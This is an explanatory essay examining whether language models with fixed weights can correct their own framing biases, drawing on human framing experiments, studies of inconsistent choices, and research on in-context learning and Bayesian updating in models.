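# Can a language model with fixed weights correct its own framing biases?

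## The claim and the terms it depends on

People often answer a question differently when its wording changes but its facts do not. In the best-known example, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease outbreak expected to kill 600 people. The students had to choose between two programs for fighting it. One group read about the programs in terms of lives saved, and another in terms of deaths.

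| | "Saved" description (152 students) | "Die" description (155 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Sure option | 200 people saved. Chosen by 72% | 400 people die. Chosen by 22% |
| Gamble | One-in-three chance of saving all 600, two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Chosen by 28% | One-in-three chance that nobody dies, two-in-three chance that all 600 die. Chosen by 78% |

The two columns describe the same programs, because deaths equal 600 minus the number saved. Saving 200 people means 400 deaths. In the gamble, saving all 600 means no deaths and saving nobody means 600 deaths, with the same probabilities in both columns. The gamble saves 200 people on average (a third of 600), the same number as the sure option, so a reasonable person could prefer either program. But it is hard to defend preferring the sure option under one description and the gamble under the other.

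Each student saw only one description, so the 50-point gap is a difference between groups, not a change in any one student's choice. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of such students would have chosen differently had they read the other description.

A *frame* is one of several descriptions of the same problem, such as "200 saved" and "400 die" out of 600. (Tversky and Kahneman used "decision frame" a little differently, to mean the chooser's own conception of the problem, which depends partly on the wording and partly on habit and character.) A *framing effect* is a systematic difference between the answers given to two equivalent descriptions. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) reports an example beyond the disease problem, from a study of lung cancer treatment by McNeil and colleagues. Unlike surgery, radiation carried no immediate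 risk of death, but it gave patients worse odds of being alive after five years. The share of respondents who favored radiation was 18% when the statistics were given as survival rates and 44% when the same statistics were given as death rates. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients.

A framing effect violates *invariance*, the principle that equivalent descriptions of a problem should lead to the same choice. Theories of rational choice usually assume invariance without listing it as an axiom. In *Choices, Values, and Frames*, Kahneman and Tversky (1984) make the chooser the judge of equivalence. If a person would recognize two versions as equivalent when she sees them side by side, she should make the same choice when she sees them separately. Correcting a framing bias means reaching an answer that no longer depends on the description. Invariance does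 not determine which answer is right, and for the disease problem there may be no further fact about which program to choose.

A switch between frames is clear evidence of a bias only if the reader, human or machine, had good reason to take the two descriptions as equivalent. Jou, Shanteau and Harris (1996), in *An information processing view of framing effects*, objected that the original story never explains why saving 200 people should entail the deaths of the other 400. A reader might take those deaths to be uncertain, or to lie in some indefinite future. They gave 320 students eight problems about endangered lives or property, and explained the link to half of the students. In the disease problem, the explanation was a shortage of medicine. There was enough to cure 200 patients, or the doctors could divide it among all 600 and risk giving everyone too little. Without an explanation,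 students made the cautious choice 64% of the time in the gain frame and 36% in the loss frame. With one, the figures were 48% and 46%, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

### Weights, context and chats

A large language model is a program that writes text one *token* at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission wrote for Congress, describes a model's parameters as learned numerical values that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Most of these values are *weights*, and people commonly use the word for all of them. *Training* sets the weights. A computer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the numbers so that the model predicts the text better. Developers then usually train it further on examples of good answers or on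 people's ratings of its replies.

Once training is over, the model produces text by repeating one step. It takes all the text before it, which is its *context*, and computes a probability for every possible next token:

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t;\ \theta)$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_t$ are the tokens in the context and $\theta$ stands for the weights. The software then draws one token according to these probabilities (*sampling*), adds it to the context and repeats. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers on different runs, so if one run under each frame gives two different answers, the difference could be due to chance. For this reason, a framing effect in a model is a difference between two rates. For the disease problem, it is the share of runs that choose the sure option under "saved" minus the share that choose it under "die". For the students in the 1981 study, the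 difference is 0.72 − 0.22 = 0.50.

A *chat* is one conversation with its own context, which holds the user's messages, any instructions from the developer, any supplied documents and the model's replies so far. A new chat starts without the old text unless something adds it. Many products add some of it through features with names like "memory". Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that a chatbot that recalls a user's name has looked it up and has it in the context, while its weights are unchanged.

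### The argument

From these facts it can seem a short step to a conclusion about what models are unable to do. Written out in full, the reasoning has four premises:

1. A model's weights do not change while it is in use.
2. A model's weights hold its biases, including its tendency to answer differently under different frames.
3. Revising a bias requires changing whatever holds it.
4. People revise their answers when they notice that two descriptions present the same problem.

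Therefore a language model in use, unlike a person, cannot correct its own framing biases. So every new chat with the same context repeats the error, even if the last one ended with the error corrected.

Premise 1 accurately describes how companies normally run these systems. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, developers train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and release it; to improve it, they train a new version separately and release that. This practice could change, because researchers are working on *continual learning*, in which a model's weights would keep changing as it processes new material. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel did not expect a solution within the next few years, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more hopeful. According to the Oxford post, from January 2026, the leading models did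 not yet use continual learning at scale. If they do in future, the argument will no longer apply in its present form.

The title of a Tech Trenches blog post, *The Bias Lives in the Weights*, is a popular version of premise 2. The writer spent 90 minutes trying to get a leading model to admit a bias toward the company that made it. When asked about users' complaints, the model cited four favorable verdicts from other firms. The writer then asked whether those firms had commercial ties to the model's maker. All four were paying customers, and the model conceded the point at once. The writer concludes that whatever training puts into the weights stays there, but doesn't say how to interpret the model's changed answer. It could be called a correction or agreement with whatever the user said last.

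The argument depends mostly on premise 3, and Steven Byrnes (2026) defends a related but more careful claim. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he holds that a model's real understanding has to be in its weights and not in its context. In the discussion under that post, he imagines training a model on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail at tricky questions that go beyond the books, because it would read every page with no prior knowledge of the subject each time it produced a token. A human student given the same books and a notepad would learn to answer such questions in weeks or months, but she would do it by changing the "weights" in her brain, and the notepad would be incidental. Other commenters disagreed, arguing that text a model writes changes its later output,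 so it could build up explanations for itself.

Nobody has run this experiment, as Byrnes says. Even if he is right about how it would turn out, the result may not apply to framing. Linear algebra consists of many unfamiliar concepts that depend on one another, whereas seeing that "200 saved" and "400 die" describe the same outcome takes one subtraction, which any current model learned in training. Premise 3 could therefore hold for learning new concepts without holding for applying known ones to a problem described in a slanted way.

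The corollary also has supporters. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares the loss of everything learned in a chat to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories. The Oxford post describes a hypothetical coding assistant that still makes the same mistake on a team's code after a hundred corrections. Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quotes Patel's complaint that models do not get better over time as a human would and that users are stuck with the abilities they get "out of the box". Lambert objects that Patel expects models to be more like people than they need to be. A textbook chapter from Manning counts an unchanging model as a strength, because a process built on it is repeatable.

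Taken literally, though, the corollary is slightly too strong. The same weights and context give the same probabilities, but sampling can still produce different answers. The tendency to err therefore recurs in each new chat, even if a particular error doesn't.

The meaning of "bias" also shifts between premises. In premise 2 it is a standing tendency, while premise 4 is about people revising an answer. A student who changes her mind about the disease programs after seeing both versions has made one choice consistent, but a question about surgery may sway her just as easily next week. A fair comparison must hold the model and the person to the same standard, either correcting an answer or losing a tendency.

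The next section, "What people do when a problem is described a second way", covers the evidence on premise 4, where people's own record is mixed. "What fixed weights do and do not fix" covers premises 1 to 3, and "Separate chats with the same context, and how to test for a correction" covers the corollary.

### Four achievements under one name

"Self-correction" can refer to at least four different achievements, and a person or a model might manage some of them without the others.

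- **Not being swayed by the first frame.** The chooser sees one description and gives the answer that the other description would also have drawn.
- **Noticing that two descriptions match.** The chooser recognizes "200 saved" and "400 die" as the same outcome.
- **Settling on one answer.** Having noticed the match, the chooser gives up one of two conflicting answers, or finds a third position that covers both descriptions.
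- **Keeping the correction for next time.** The chooser meets the problem again, or one like it, and does not have to start over.

Tversky and Kahneman drew most of these distinctions in 1981. They compared a frame to a viewpoint in the mountains. A hiker who sees the apparent relative height of two peaks change as she walks will conclude that some of her impressions were wrong, even if she can't measure the peaks. Similarly, they expected that discovering a conflict between frames would normally lead people to reconsider. But they held that people are normally unaware of the alternative frames, and that those who do detect an inconsistency are often unsure how to resolve it. Comparing the frames makes one answer plainly better for some problems, but not for the disease problem, so a person can notice that its two versions are equivalent and still not know which preference to drop.

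Tversky and Kahneman's 1986 article describes two ways a chooser can resist the first frame without noticing a conflict. The first is to translate every problem into one standard form before judging it, for instance by always counting survivors. The second is to rank options by their average outcome alone, which makes the two disease programs tie under both descriptions. People do something like the translation effortlessly when they listen to speech, quickly forgetting whether a sentence was active or passive, but they do not do it spontaneously when they make choices.

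Experiments on models also tend to measure one achievement at a time. "Whether longer reasoning removes the effect of a frame" covers resistance to a single frame. "What changes when the model is shown the other description" covers noticing that the two descriptions match and settling on an answer. "Revising an answer already given" covers settling when the model has already given an answer and gets no new information. The corollary about new chats covers keeping a correction.

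The argument's conclusion is also that a model *cannot* correct itself, which is much stronger than saying that it usually does not. If models failed nine times in ten, that would support the weaker claim but leave the stronger one unproven. A single kind of case in which a model with unchanged weights dependably corrected a framing error would refute the stronger claim, though we would learn little from it about how models usually behave. The success would have to be dependable because answers can agree across frames by chance. A model that picked between the two disease programs at random would give matching answers half the time without correcting anything.

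## What people do when a problem is described a second way

Premise 4 depends on people noticing that two descriptions describe the same facts, but they rarely get both together. A patient usually hears either the survival rate or the death rate for an operation, and has to work out the other herself.

### Thinking harder about one description

Psychologists have disagreed about whether thinking more reduces framing effects. Some think frames mislead careless readers, who would come up with the other description if they slowed down. Others compare a frame to an optical illusion, which persists however long a person looks at it. By the early 2000s many researchers had accepted the first view, based on a few studies with conflicting results. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, tested that view on a larger scale, with 365 Princeton undergraduates and seven problems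 from earlier research.

In the first study, each student saw only one description of any problem. Half the students had to give a brief reason for each choice. Everyone also completed the Need for Cognition scale, an 18-statement questionnaire that measures how much a person enjoys demanding thought. If thinking protects people from framing, the frames should have had less effect on students who gave reasons and on students with high scores.

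All seven problems produced clear framing effects. In five of them students chose between two options:

| Problem | Answer counted | One description | The other description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease outbreak | Chose the gamble | Lives saved: 28% | Deaths: 68% |
| A sure $400, or an even chance of $300 or $500 | Chose the gamble | As gains: 28% | As losses: 57% |
| A $20 theater ticket | Would buy a ticket | After losing a $20 bill: 83% | After losing a $20 ticket: 63% |
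| Two political candidates | Voted for Carl | Carl stands for the status quo: 57% | His rival does: 39% |
| Cancer treatment | Chose radiation | Survival rates: 27% | Death rates: 51% |

The other two problems asked about fairness. Students judged the same fall in real wages to be less fair when it came as a pay cut than when it came as a raise too small to keep up with prices. They also mostly wanted poor families to get a larger allowance per child than rich ones when the tax rule gave a benefit for having more children, and a smaller one when the same rule appeared as a surcharge for having fewer. (The ticket and candidate problems change slightly more than the wording, as LeBoeuf and Shafir acknowledge.)

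Neither giving reasons nor enjoying thinking reduced these effects. Of 28 statistical tests for such an influence, one was significant, about what chance would produce, and it showed a larger framing effect. On the cancer problem, the frame had a reliable effect only among the students who explained their choices. LeBoeuf and Shafir also calculated the share of each student's answers that went in the direction the frame favored. Students unaffected by frames would average 0.50. The actual average was 0.63, and students' scores had a correlation of 0.02 with their Need for Cognition scores.

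Writing down a brief reason takes little thought, so a stronger push might have done more. In an earlier study, Sieck and Yates made people think about a problem for 50 minutes before choosing, and the framing effect shrank. LeBoeuf and Shafir are unconvinced, because an 18-point gap remained on the disease problem and the long delay may have weakened the effect by distracting people from the original wording. They also cite studies in which experts were as susceptible as novices, and others in which incentives made no difference. People mostly fail to resist the first frame, which is one of the four achievements called self-correction, and ordinary effort doesn't seem to be enough.

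### Consistency without freedom from the first frame

In their second study, LeBoeuf and Shafir gave 292 Princeton students both descriptions of two problems, with unrelated tasks in between. The two versions of the disease problem came about 50 minutes apart, and those of the candidate problem about 25. The researchers changed the names between versions (programs A and B became Omega and Gamma) so that students wouldn't recognize the problem from the labels alone.

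On the disease problem, 72% of students made the same choice both times, and on the candidate problem 62% did. Of those who switched, 75% on the disease problem and 57% on the candidate problem switched in the direction expected from the framing. The rest went the other way, so some of the switching was probably carelessness or indifference. This time, students with a greater taste for thinking were more consistent. On the disease problem, 79% of those who scored above the median for it were consistent, against 65% of those below. On the candidate problem, the figures were 68% and 56%.

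LeBoeuf and Shafir interpret this result as showing that the more thoughtful students avoided inconsistency but were still influenced by the first description they saw. Among students who read about lives saved first, 25% chose the gamble, compared with 57% of those who read about deaths first. The students who enjoyed thinking were no less affected than the others. The result would be better evidence for premise 4 if noticing that the two descriptions matched had led these students to correct for the frame.

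Suppose one student reads the "saved" version first and takes the sure option. Fifty minutes later she recognizes the problem in its "die" version and takes the sure option again. A second student reads the "die" version first and picks the gamble both times. Both are consistent, but the version each student read first determined what they chose. LeBoeuf and Shafir therefore call the consistency of the thoughtful students "an artifact of sorts."

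If students had answered the second description just as students who saw it first did, 25% would have gambled under one description and 57% under the other. At least 32% would then have had to switch, so at most 68% could have been consistent. In fact, 72% were consistent, and 79% among the students who liked thinking. The samples are too small for these differences to prove anything, but they are some further evidence that some students adjusted their second answer to fit their first.

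Lawson, Larrick and colleagues report more direct evidence in *Framing, Fast and Slow*. They gave 1,846 people six types of framing problem over two sessions at least a day apart. Participants who saw both descriptions of a problem on the same page answered more consistently than those who saw one in each session. In a separate study that varied which description came first on the page, people who read the gain description first were more likely to choose the sure option under both. Lawson and colleagues conclude that people anchor on whichever frame they read first and then make their second answer agree with it. People who were made to go slowly were no more consistent than people who were left alone.

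This result also bears on two older studies, one by McNeil and colleagues and one by the political scientist James Druckman. Both included a version of a problem that mentioned lives saved and lives lost together. In each study, the share of people choosing the gamble fell between the shares for the two separate versions. Druckman took the mixed version as measuring what people prefer when no particular frame influences them. McNeil and colleagues claimed only that it draws attention to the good and bad sides of the outcomes. This more cautious interpretation seems safer if the order of two descriptions on a page can shift the answer.

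People also have to recognize that the second description is of a problem they have already seen, which is harder after a delay. LeBoeuf and Shafir report that when Levin and colleagues (2002) presented the two versions of several problems a week apart, people who enjoy thinking were no more consistent than anyone else. This fits LeBoeuf and Shafir's account, since people who have forgotten their first answer can't try to match it.

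Lawson and colleagues found that people who were good with numbers, or who did well on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, were more consistent even when they saw the two descriptions on different days. Both results may be right, because these tests measure skill, whereas the Need for Cognition scale measures a taste for thinking, and the gap was a day rather than a week. Some people may convert "400 die" into "200 saved" without prompting, or they may just have better memories.

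### Showing people their own contradictions

No one in these experiments pointed out a contradiction to the participants. Premise 4 is about people who have noticed a contradiction, and several groups of economists have studied this by showing people their own conflicting choices.

*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) reports an experiment with three stages. In the first, 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, decided which general rules they wanted their choices to follow. Six of the rules were standard principles of rational choice. Transitivity, for example, requires someone who chooses A over B and B over C to choose A over C. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires someone who picks A from a menu of A, B and C to pick A again when C is removed. If a subject accepted a rule, the researchers might later use it to choose for them, with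 real money at stake. To check that subjects weren't accepting every rule they saw, the researchers also included the opposite of each one. Subjects accepted the standard rules about 85% of the time and the opposites about 10% of the time.

In the second stage, subjects chose between lotteries, many of which earlier researchers had used to show people breaking these rules. Wanting to follow a rule did not make subjects more likely to follow it. They broke the rules they had accepted 30% of the time and the rules they had declined 24% of the time, a difference small enough to be chance.

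In the third stage, the computer showed each subject every case in which her choices broke a rule she had accepted. The rule and the choices appeared side by side, with an explanation of the conflict. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing. Across 468 conflicts, subjects changed their choices to fit the rule in 47%, dropped the rule in 13% and left the contradiction unresolved in 37%.

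Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the subject's own standards. The 37% count against premise 4, because these subjects were shown the contradiction and left it unresolved. Tiredness may partly explain this. In a version of the experiment where declining a rule cost a dollar, subjects left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last.

The overall figure also averages over large differences between rules. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the same data one rule at a time, correcting for some subjects and rules supplying far more conflicts than others. They tested whether people revised their choices to fit a standard rule more often than to fit its opposite, as they should if they revise because they find the rule convincing. The difference remained for transitivity and for independence of irrelevant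 alternatives, but not for the other four rules. In at least one case the test was weak, because hardly anyone had accepted the opposite rule.

Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment with 451 people in the United States, covering only independence of irrelevant alternatives. Participants who had accepted the rule and broken it revised their choices to fit it 21% of the time, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The effect is real, but the original laboratory subjects had revised more often, 71% and 17% of the time on the same measure. The online participants were also much less selective about which rules they accepted. 78% accepted the standard rule and 51% accepted its opposite, so at least 29% accepted both. Accepting an abstract rule may therefore be weak evidence of what a person is committed to.

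Another method is to give people reasons against the choices they have just made and let them choose again. Bayle and colleagues describe two large studies in which Humphrey and Kruse did this for the independence axiom, a different principle despite its name. Roughly, it holds that whatever two gambles have in common should not affect the choice between them. Violations persisted, as they had in a study of 29 people that Slovic and Tversky published in 1974.

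People who persist may have understood the principle and rejected it, or may not have followed the reasoning. Bayle and colleagues favor the first explanation for the independence axiom. But they note that three of the four rules without a reliable effect involve lotteries built out of other lotteries, which are hard to think through even for someone who wants to obey the rule.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, argue that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design favored the standard rules because showing them next to absurd ones made them look more sensible, and because people who had declined a rule never got the chance to show that they were breaking it on purpose. In their own experiment, 237 people in Bonn saw four standard rules and no absurd ones. The layout showed how the outcomes of the two lotteries lined up, so people could see where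 they might regret a choice. Everyone then reviewed all the relevant choices, whether or not they broke a rule.

Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and repairing their choices, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. About 70% of the violations that fit either definition were intentional. When they excluded everyone who had declined the rule at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had done, the intentional share fell by roughly 30 percentage points for every rule. So the two teams disagree partly about whom to count. The narrower group seems right for premise 4, which is about people who accept that two situations call for the same answer. Even in that group, close to half of the clear-cut violations of transitivity were intentional.

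### Two frames on one screen

None of these rules requires people to make the same choice when the same options are described differently. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, come closest to testing what people do when they see that they have violated that requirement. They asked 596 Cornell students to choose hypothetical retirement investments and presented the same investments in seven ways. One screen showed plans in which a 50% chance led to another 50% chance. Another showed the same plans with the two chances multiplied into a single 25% chance. Students chose one of the plans 25% of the time on the first screen and 43% on the second.

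After the students made all their choices, the computer showed them pairs of their answers side by side and asked whether it made sense for the two to differ. A student who thought they should match could pick either answer for both. She could also change her mind and keep both answers as they were, or swap them. About half of the pairs already matched. These served as a placebo, to measure how often people change an answer merely because they are asked about it.

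The main results come from the 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later. They revised conflicting answers toward agreement 46.0% of the time and changed answers that already agreed only 1.9% of the time. Of the pairs that could have conflicted, 22.4% did at the outset and 8.4% did by the end of the second session, after several rounds of review. One kind of conflict did not decline. It arose when students chose differently depending on whether they had turned down a safe investment earlier in the same plan, and the researchers suggest that some people may care about that earlier choice on reflection.

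When students revised an answer, the researchers asked why. The most common reason was that the first choice had been a mistake (45.7%), and another was that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted (38.4%). When students kept two different answers, they said 56.8% of the time that the situations really were different, and 24.9% of the time that some options were equally good to them.

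This is the best support for premise 4 in the human research, but the money was imaginary. Benjamin and colleagues also admit that their wording may have hinted at an error, since the screen told students they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other in another. The placebo pairs cannot rule this out, because a screen showing two matching answers contained no such hint.

It is also unclear whether the students escaped the influence of the frames or only made their answers consistent. If revision brings people closer to what they really prefer, their final answers should match across the two sessions more often than their first answers did. The match rate rose only slightly, from 68.1% for first answers to 72.2% for final answers. The researchers had also thought people might revise toward whatever they had chosen under the simplest description, but found no sign of it.

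Some of the contradictions students had corrected came back by the second session, but students still began it with fewer than they had at the start of the first. They are unlikely to have improved just by remembering particular answers, because the roughly four in five students who now faced different amounts of money also improved. Benjamin and colleagues think it more likely that students had learned to take more care to be consistent.

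### When a different answer is not a mistake

Premise 4 assumes that a person who responds differently to two equivalent descriptions has something to correct. The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie questioned this in 2006. Two logically equivalent descriptions can still give a listener different information, because speakers choose their words for reasons. For example, people are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full. Someone who hears "half empty" can therefore reasonably guess that the glass was full before, even though "half full" describes the same amount of water. Similarly, a surgeon who talks about the patients who survive may be hinting that she recommends the operation, and a patient who takes the hint has made no error of reasoning.

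Jou, Shanteau and Harris similarly argued that readers of the disease problem fill in what the story leaves out. Both arguments imply that groups given different descriptions answer differently partly because they respond sensibly to what the words suggest.

However, the argument applies only when a speaker's choice of words reflects something the listener would like to know. The same computer program showed the Cornell students both screens, and each screen gave every amount and probability. It is hard to think of anything useful a student could infer from seeing "25%" instead of a half of a half. Many of those who revised such answers also called their first one a mistake, which they would have had no reason to do if they had been responding to a hint.

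Sher and McKenzie's point about hints can excuse a person's first answer, but it gives her no reason to keep two different answers once she has heard both descriptions. She then has whatever information each description carries and can use all of it to reach one answer. If she learns that the experimenter chose the description by tossing a coin, she knows that the wording carried no information.

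### What to ask of a model

A fair test puts models and people under the same conditions. People who read only one description are swayed by it whether or not they think hard, so a model that shows a framing effect on a single prompt does no worse than they do. A model that sees both descriptions in one chat, with other material in between, should be compared with the Princeton students, about seven in ten of whom gave matching answers to the disease problem.

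If someone shows the model its own conflicting answers and asks whether they should differ, its revision rate should be compared with that of the Cornell students, who revised a little under half the time. The students also kept almost all of their matching answers, and a model should have to do the same. Otherwise a model that changed its answer whenever anyone questioned it would pass easily.

People sometimes answer the same question differently even when its description hasn't changed. In one version of their experiment, Herweg and colleagues gave 112 people two pairs of identical choices, and 27% answered at least one pair inconsistently. Requiring a model to agree perfectly across frames would therefore hold it to a higher standard than people meet within a single frame.

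Giving the same answer to both descriptions of a problem should count for no more in a model than in a student. A model that chooses the sure option both times when "saved" comes first, and the gamble both times when "die" comes first, has done as well as the more thoughtful students at Princeton. An answer that didn't depend on the order would be better, but there is little evidence that people reach one by noticing a conflict.

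People are better than models at keeping a correction. When the Cornell students returned after several weeks, they contradicted themselves less than they had at the start, although nobody had reminded them of their earlier answers. A model loses the correction in a new chat that doesn't include the old text.

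## What fixed weights do and do not fix

A model's fixed weights determine how it turns a context into probabilities for the next token. Its answer to a question can still vary, because the answer also depends on the context, which grows with every word the model writes.

Suppose a model reads the "die" version of the disease problem and reasons in writing before it chooses. It may write, "400 deaths out of 600 means 200 people live, so this is the same as saving 200." From then on, its context contains both descriptions, although the user supplied only one. The weights are the same, but they now apply to a different input, much as a spreadsheet formula gives a new result when someone edits a cell it refers to.

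Premise 2, that the weights hold a model's biases, is right about tendencies. If a model usually gambles after reading "400 die" and nothing else, that tendency is a property of its weights and will last as long as they stay the same. Premise 3, that revising a bias requires changing whatever holds it, is therefore nearly true by definition for the tendency. But it is false for the answer, because a model can start out leaning toward the gamble and end up choosing the sure option without any change to its weights.

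### How often a model notices, and how much it matters

Basic probability theory gives a way to measure how much a model's own reasoning changes its answers. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ an answer and $r$ a possible reasoning text. The probability of the answer is a sum over everything the model might write first:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r)$$

$p(r \mid x)$ is the chance that the model writes the text $r$, and $p(y \mid x, r)$ is the chance that it then gives the answer $y$. Both depend on the weights.

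Here is an invented example. A model that reads the loss wording gambles 62% of the time if it has not written that the two wordings match, and only 5% of the time if it has. It writes this in 30% of its runs. Its overall rate of gambling is

$$0.70 \times 0.62 + 0.30 \times 0.05 = 0.449,$$

or about 45%. The model's own sentences have lowered the rate by 17 points with no change of weights.

A lower rate of gambling is not yet a smaller framing effect, which also depends on the gain wording. Suppose that under the gain wording the same model gambles 20% of the time without the observation and 5% with it, and makes the observation equally often. Its overall rate there is 15.5%. The framing effect was 62 − 20 = 42 points without any noticing, and it is now about 29. More generally, if the model notices the match in a share $q$ of its runs under both wordings, then

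$$\text{framing effect} = (1-q)\,G_0 + q\,G_1,$$

where $G_0$ is the gap between wordings in runs where it doesn't notice and $G_1$ is the gap in runs where it does. In the example $G_1$ is zero, so noticing in 30% of runs removes 30% of the effect. To bring the effect below 5 points, the model would have to notice in about 88% of runs. If $G_1$ is large, because the model sees that the wordings match and still favors the answer that suits the one it was given, then noticing every time would not be enough.

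Whether a model can correct itself depends on how often it generates an observation that its framing is biased, and how much that observation changes its answer. Researchers can measure the first by counting how often the observation appears, and the second by pasting it into the context themselves and comparing the answers. This is a cleaner intervention than any way of giving a person a thought, because the text so far determines everything a model carries from one token to the next. The probability of answer $y$ given prompt $x$ and observation $r$, $p(y \mid x, r)$, is therefore the same whether the model or a researcher wrote $r$.

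The formula doesn't favor either side. A reasoning text that focuses on the 400 deaths could push the rate of gambling above 62%. "Whether longer reasoning removes the effect of a frame" covers what effect reasoning has on framing in practice.

### Learning from the context

Models can learn a lot from their context. If a prompt contains a few solved examples of an unfamiliar task, a large model will often do the next one correctly. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) names unchanged parameters as a main difference between in-context learning and training. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) also applies the term to learning a new language from material in the prompt.

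In-context learning has two main explanations, which may be compatible. One treats it as approximate Bayesian updating. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a probability for each hypothesis (the *prior*), multiplies it by how well that hypothesis predicts the evidence, and rescales the results to add up to one (the *posterior*). On this account, training gives the model a prior over the tasks it might face, and the prompt is evidence about which one it faces. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) develops the idea mathematically and argues that uncertainty about the current task, as well as training, limits how well a model performs in use.

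The other account is that a model reading a prompt in effect runs a learning algorithm. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, give a precise version for the *transformer*, the design behind most current language models. In a transformer, an attention layer gathers information from the context and passes it to a small network, whose first step is to multiply it by a matrix of weights $W$. Let $A(C,x)$ be what the attention layer produces for a token $x$ when the context $C$ is present, and $A(x)$ what it produces when $C$ is missing. In the simplest case, removing the context and replacing $W$ by $W + \Delta W$ leaves the output exactly as it was, if

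$$\Delta W = \frac{W\,[A(C,x) - A(x)]\;A(x)^{T}}{\lVert A(x) \rVert^2}.$$

We can check this by multiplying $W + \Delta W$ by $A(x)$. The factor $A(x)^{T}A(x)$ cancels the denominator, which leaves $W A(x) + W[A(C,x) - A(x)] = W A(C,x)$, the same result the network computes when the context is present.

This update is a different calculation that would have given the same result, though no computer carries it out. It still makes premise 3 hard to maintain for a single answer, because anyone who thinks revision needs different weights has to explain why a context with the same effect is not good enough.

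The theorem is weaker than it may sound, because it holds for every context and even for an untrained network. A slanted description therefore "updates" the weights just as a correction does. The update also differs for each token. Dherin and colleagues show that the successive updates can be written as gradient descent, the standard training method, but acknowledge that any sequence of updates can be written this way. The comparison is more informative in a simplified model with specially chosen weights, where reading a set of examples is equivalent to one training step that reduces the squared error on them.

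### Coins and slot machines

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use the evidence in their context well, using a task in which the right update is easy to calculate. They gave small open models 50 variants of sentences such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and measured the probabilities each model assigned to heads and tails. Every model favored heads.

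The next experiments tested two ways of changing this starting belief. Telling a model how often the coin lands on heads had little effect on models without instruction training, which mostly kept giving heads a probability of 60% to 80%. Models trained to follow instructions did better, especially when the stated figure was 0% or 100%. Showing a model a series of flips worked well. Three flips noticeably improved the predictions, although even a hundred did not bring them all the way to the correct figure.

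To see how the models updated, Gupta and colleagues showed them 100 flips of a coin whose chance of heads dropped from 75% to 25% halfway through. The models' predictions resembled Bayesian updating with a short memory. In the best-fitting formula, each new flip multiplies the influence of all earlier flips by a factor $\gamma$. Standard Bayesian updating has a $\gamma$ of 1, and the fitted values ranged from 0.31 to 0.91. A flip ten places back had about 28% of the latest flip's influence in Llama-3.1-8B ($\gamma = 0.88$) and almost none in the instruction-trained version ($\gamma = 0.47$).

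Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models' errors came mostly from poor starting beliefs, not faulty updating. This is encouraging for in-context revision, but the models' weak response to plain statements may matter more for framing. When a model detects that two wordings match, its context contains one sentence about the match, not a hundred examples. The instruction-trained models, which are more like the ones people use, at least responded to sentences.

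Updating can also be lopsided. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters*, had Claude 1.2, an early model from Anthropic, play a gambling game. It visited four casinos 24 times each, chose between two slot machines on every visit, and won either 50 cents or nothing. The prompt listed all its earlier results. The researchers fitted its choices with a standard formula from psychology, in which the expected value $V$ of a machine moves part of the way toward each new payout $r$:

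$$V_{\text{new}} = V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ was 0.86 when the payout was better than expected and 0.08 when it was worse. If the model expected 25 cents from a machine, a win would raise its estimate to 46.5 cents, while a loss would lower it only to 23. People show a milder form of the same asymmetry, and Schubert and colleagues found it in seven other language models.

The asymmetry depended on how the prompt described the game. When the model was also told what the machine it had not chosen would have paid, it learned more from bad news about that machine than from good news. When the prompt described someone else as doing the choosing, the asymmetry disappeared. The asymmetry may not be a defect, because simple artificial agents trained only to win as much as possible developed the same pattern. The models tested are also long out of date. But the study shows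 that a frame can affect how a model learns from its context as well as its first answer.

### New thinking without new data

These experiments are indirect evidence about framing, because they involve new data, such as a coin flip or a payout, while a second description of the same problem adds none. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would learn nothing from hearing "400 die" after "200 saved", since it would already have worked out everything that follows from the first description. For the same reason, it would not show a framing effect. A model that shows one has failed to draw a consequence from what it was told and needs to think further.

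Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, come closer to testing this. They invented classes of protein and lab experiments to distinguish them. The prompt gave a prior probability for each class, the exact formulas for how each class behaves in each experiment, and the results so far. The model had to give the posterior probabilities. They ran some models with reasoning mode on and then off, so the weights and the data were the same and only the written reasoning differed.

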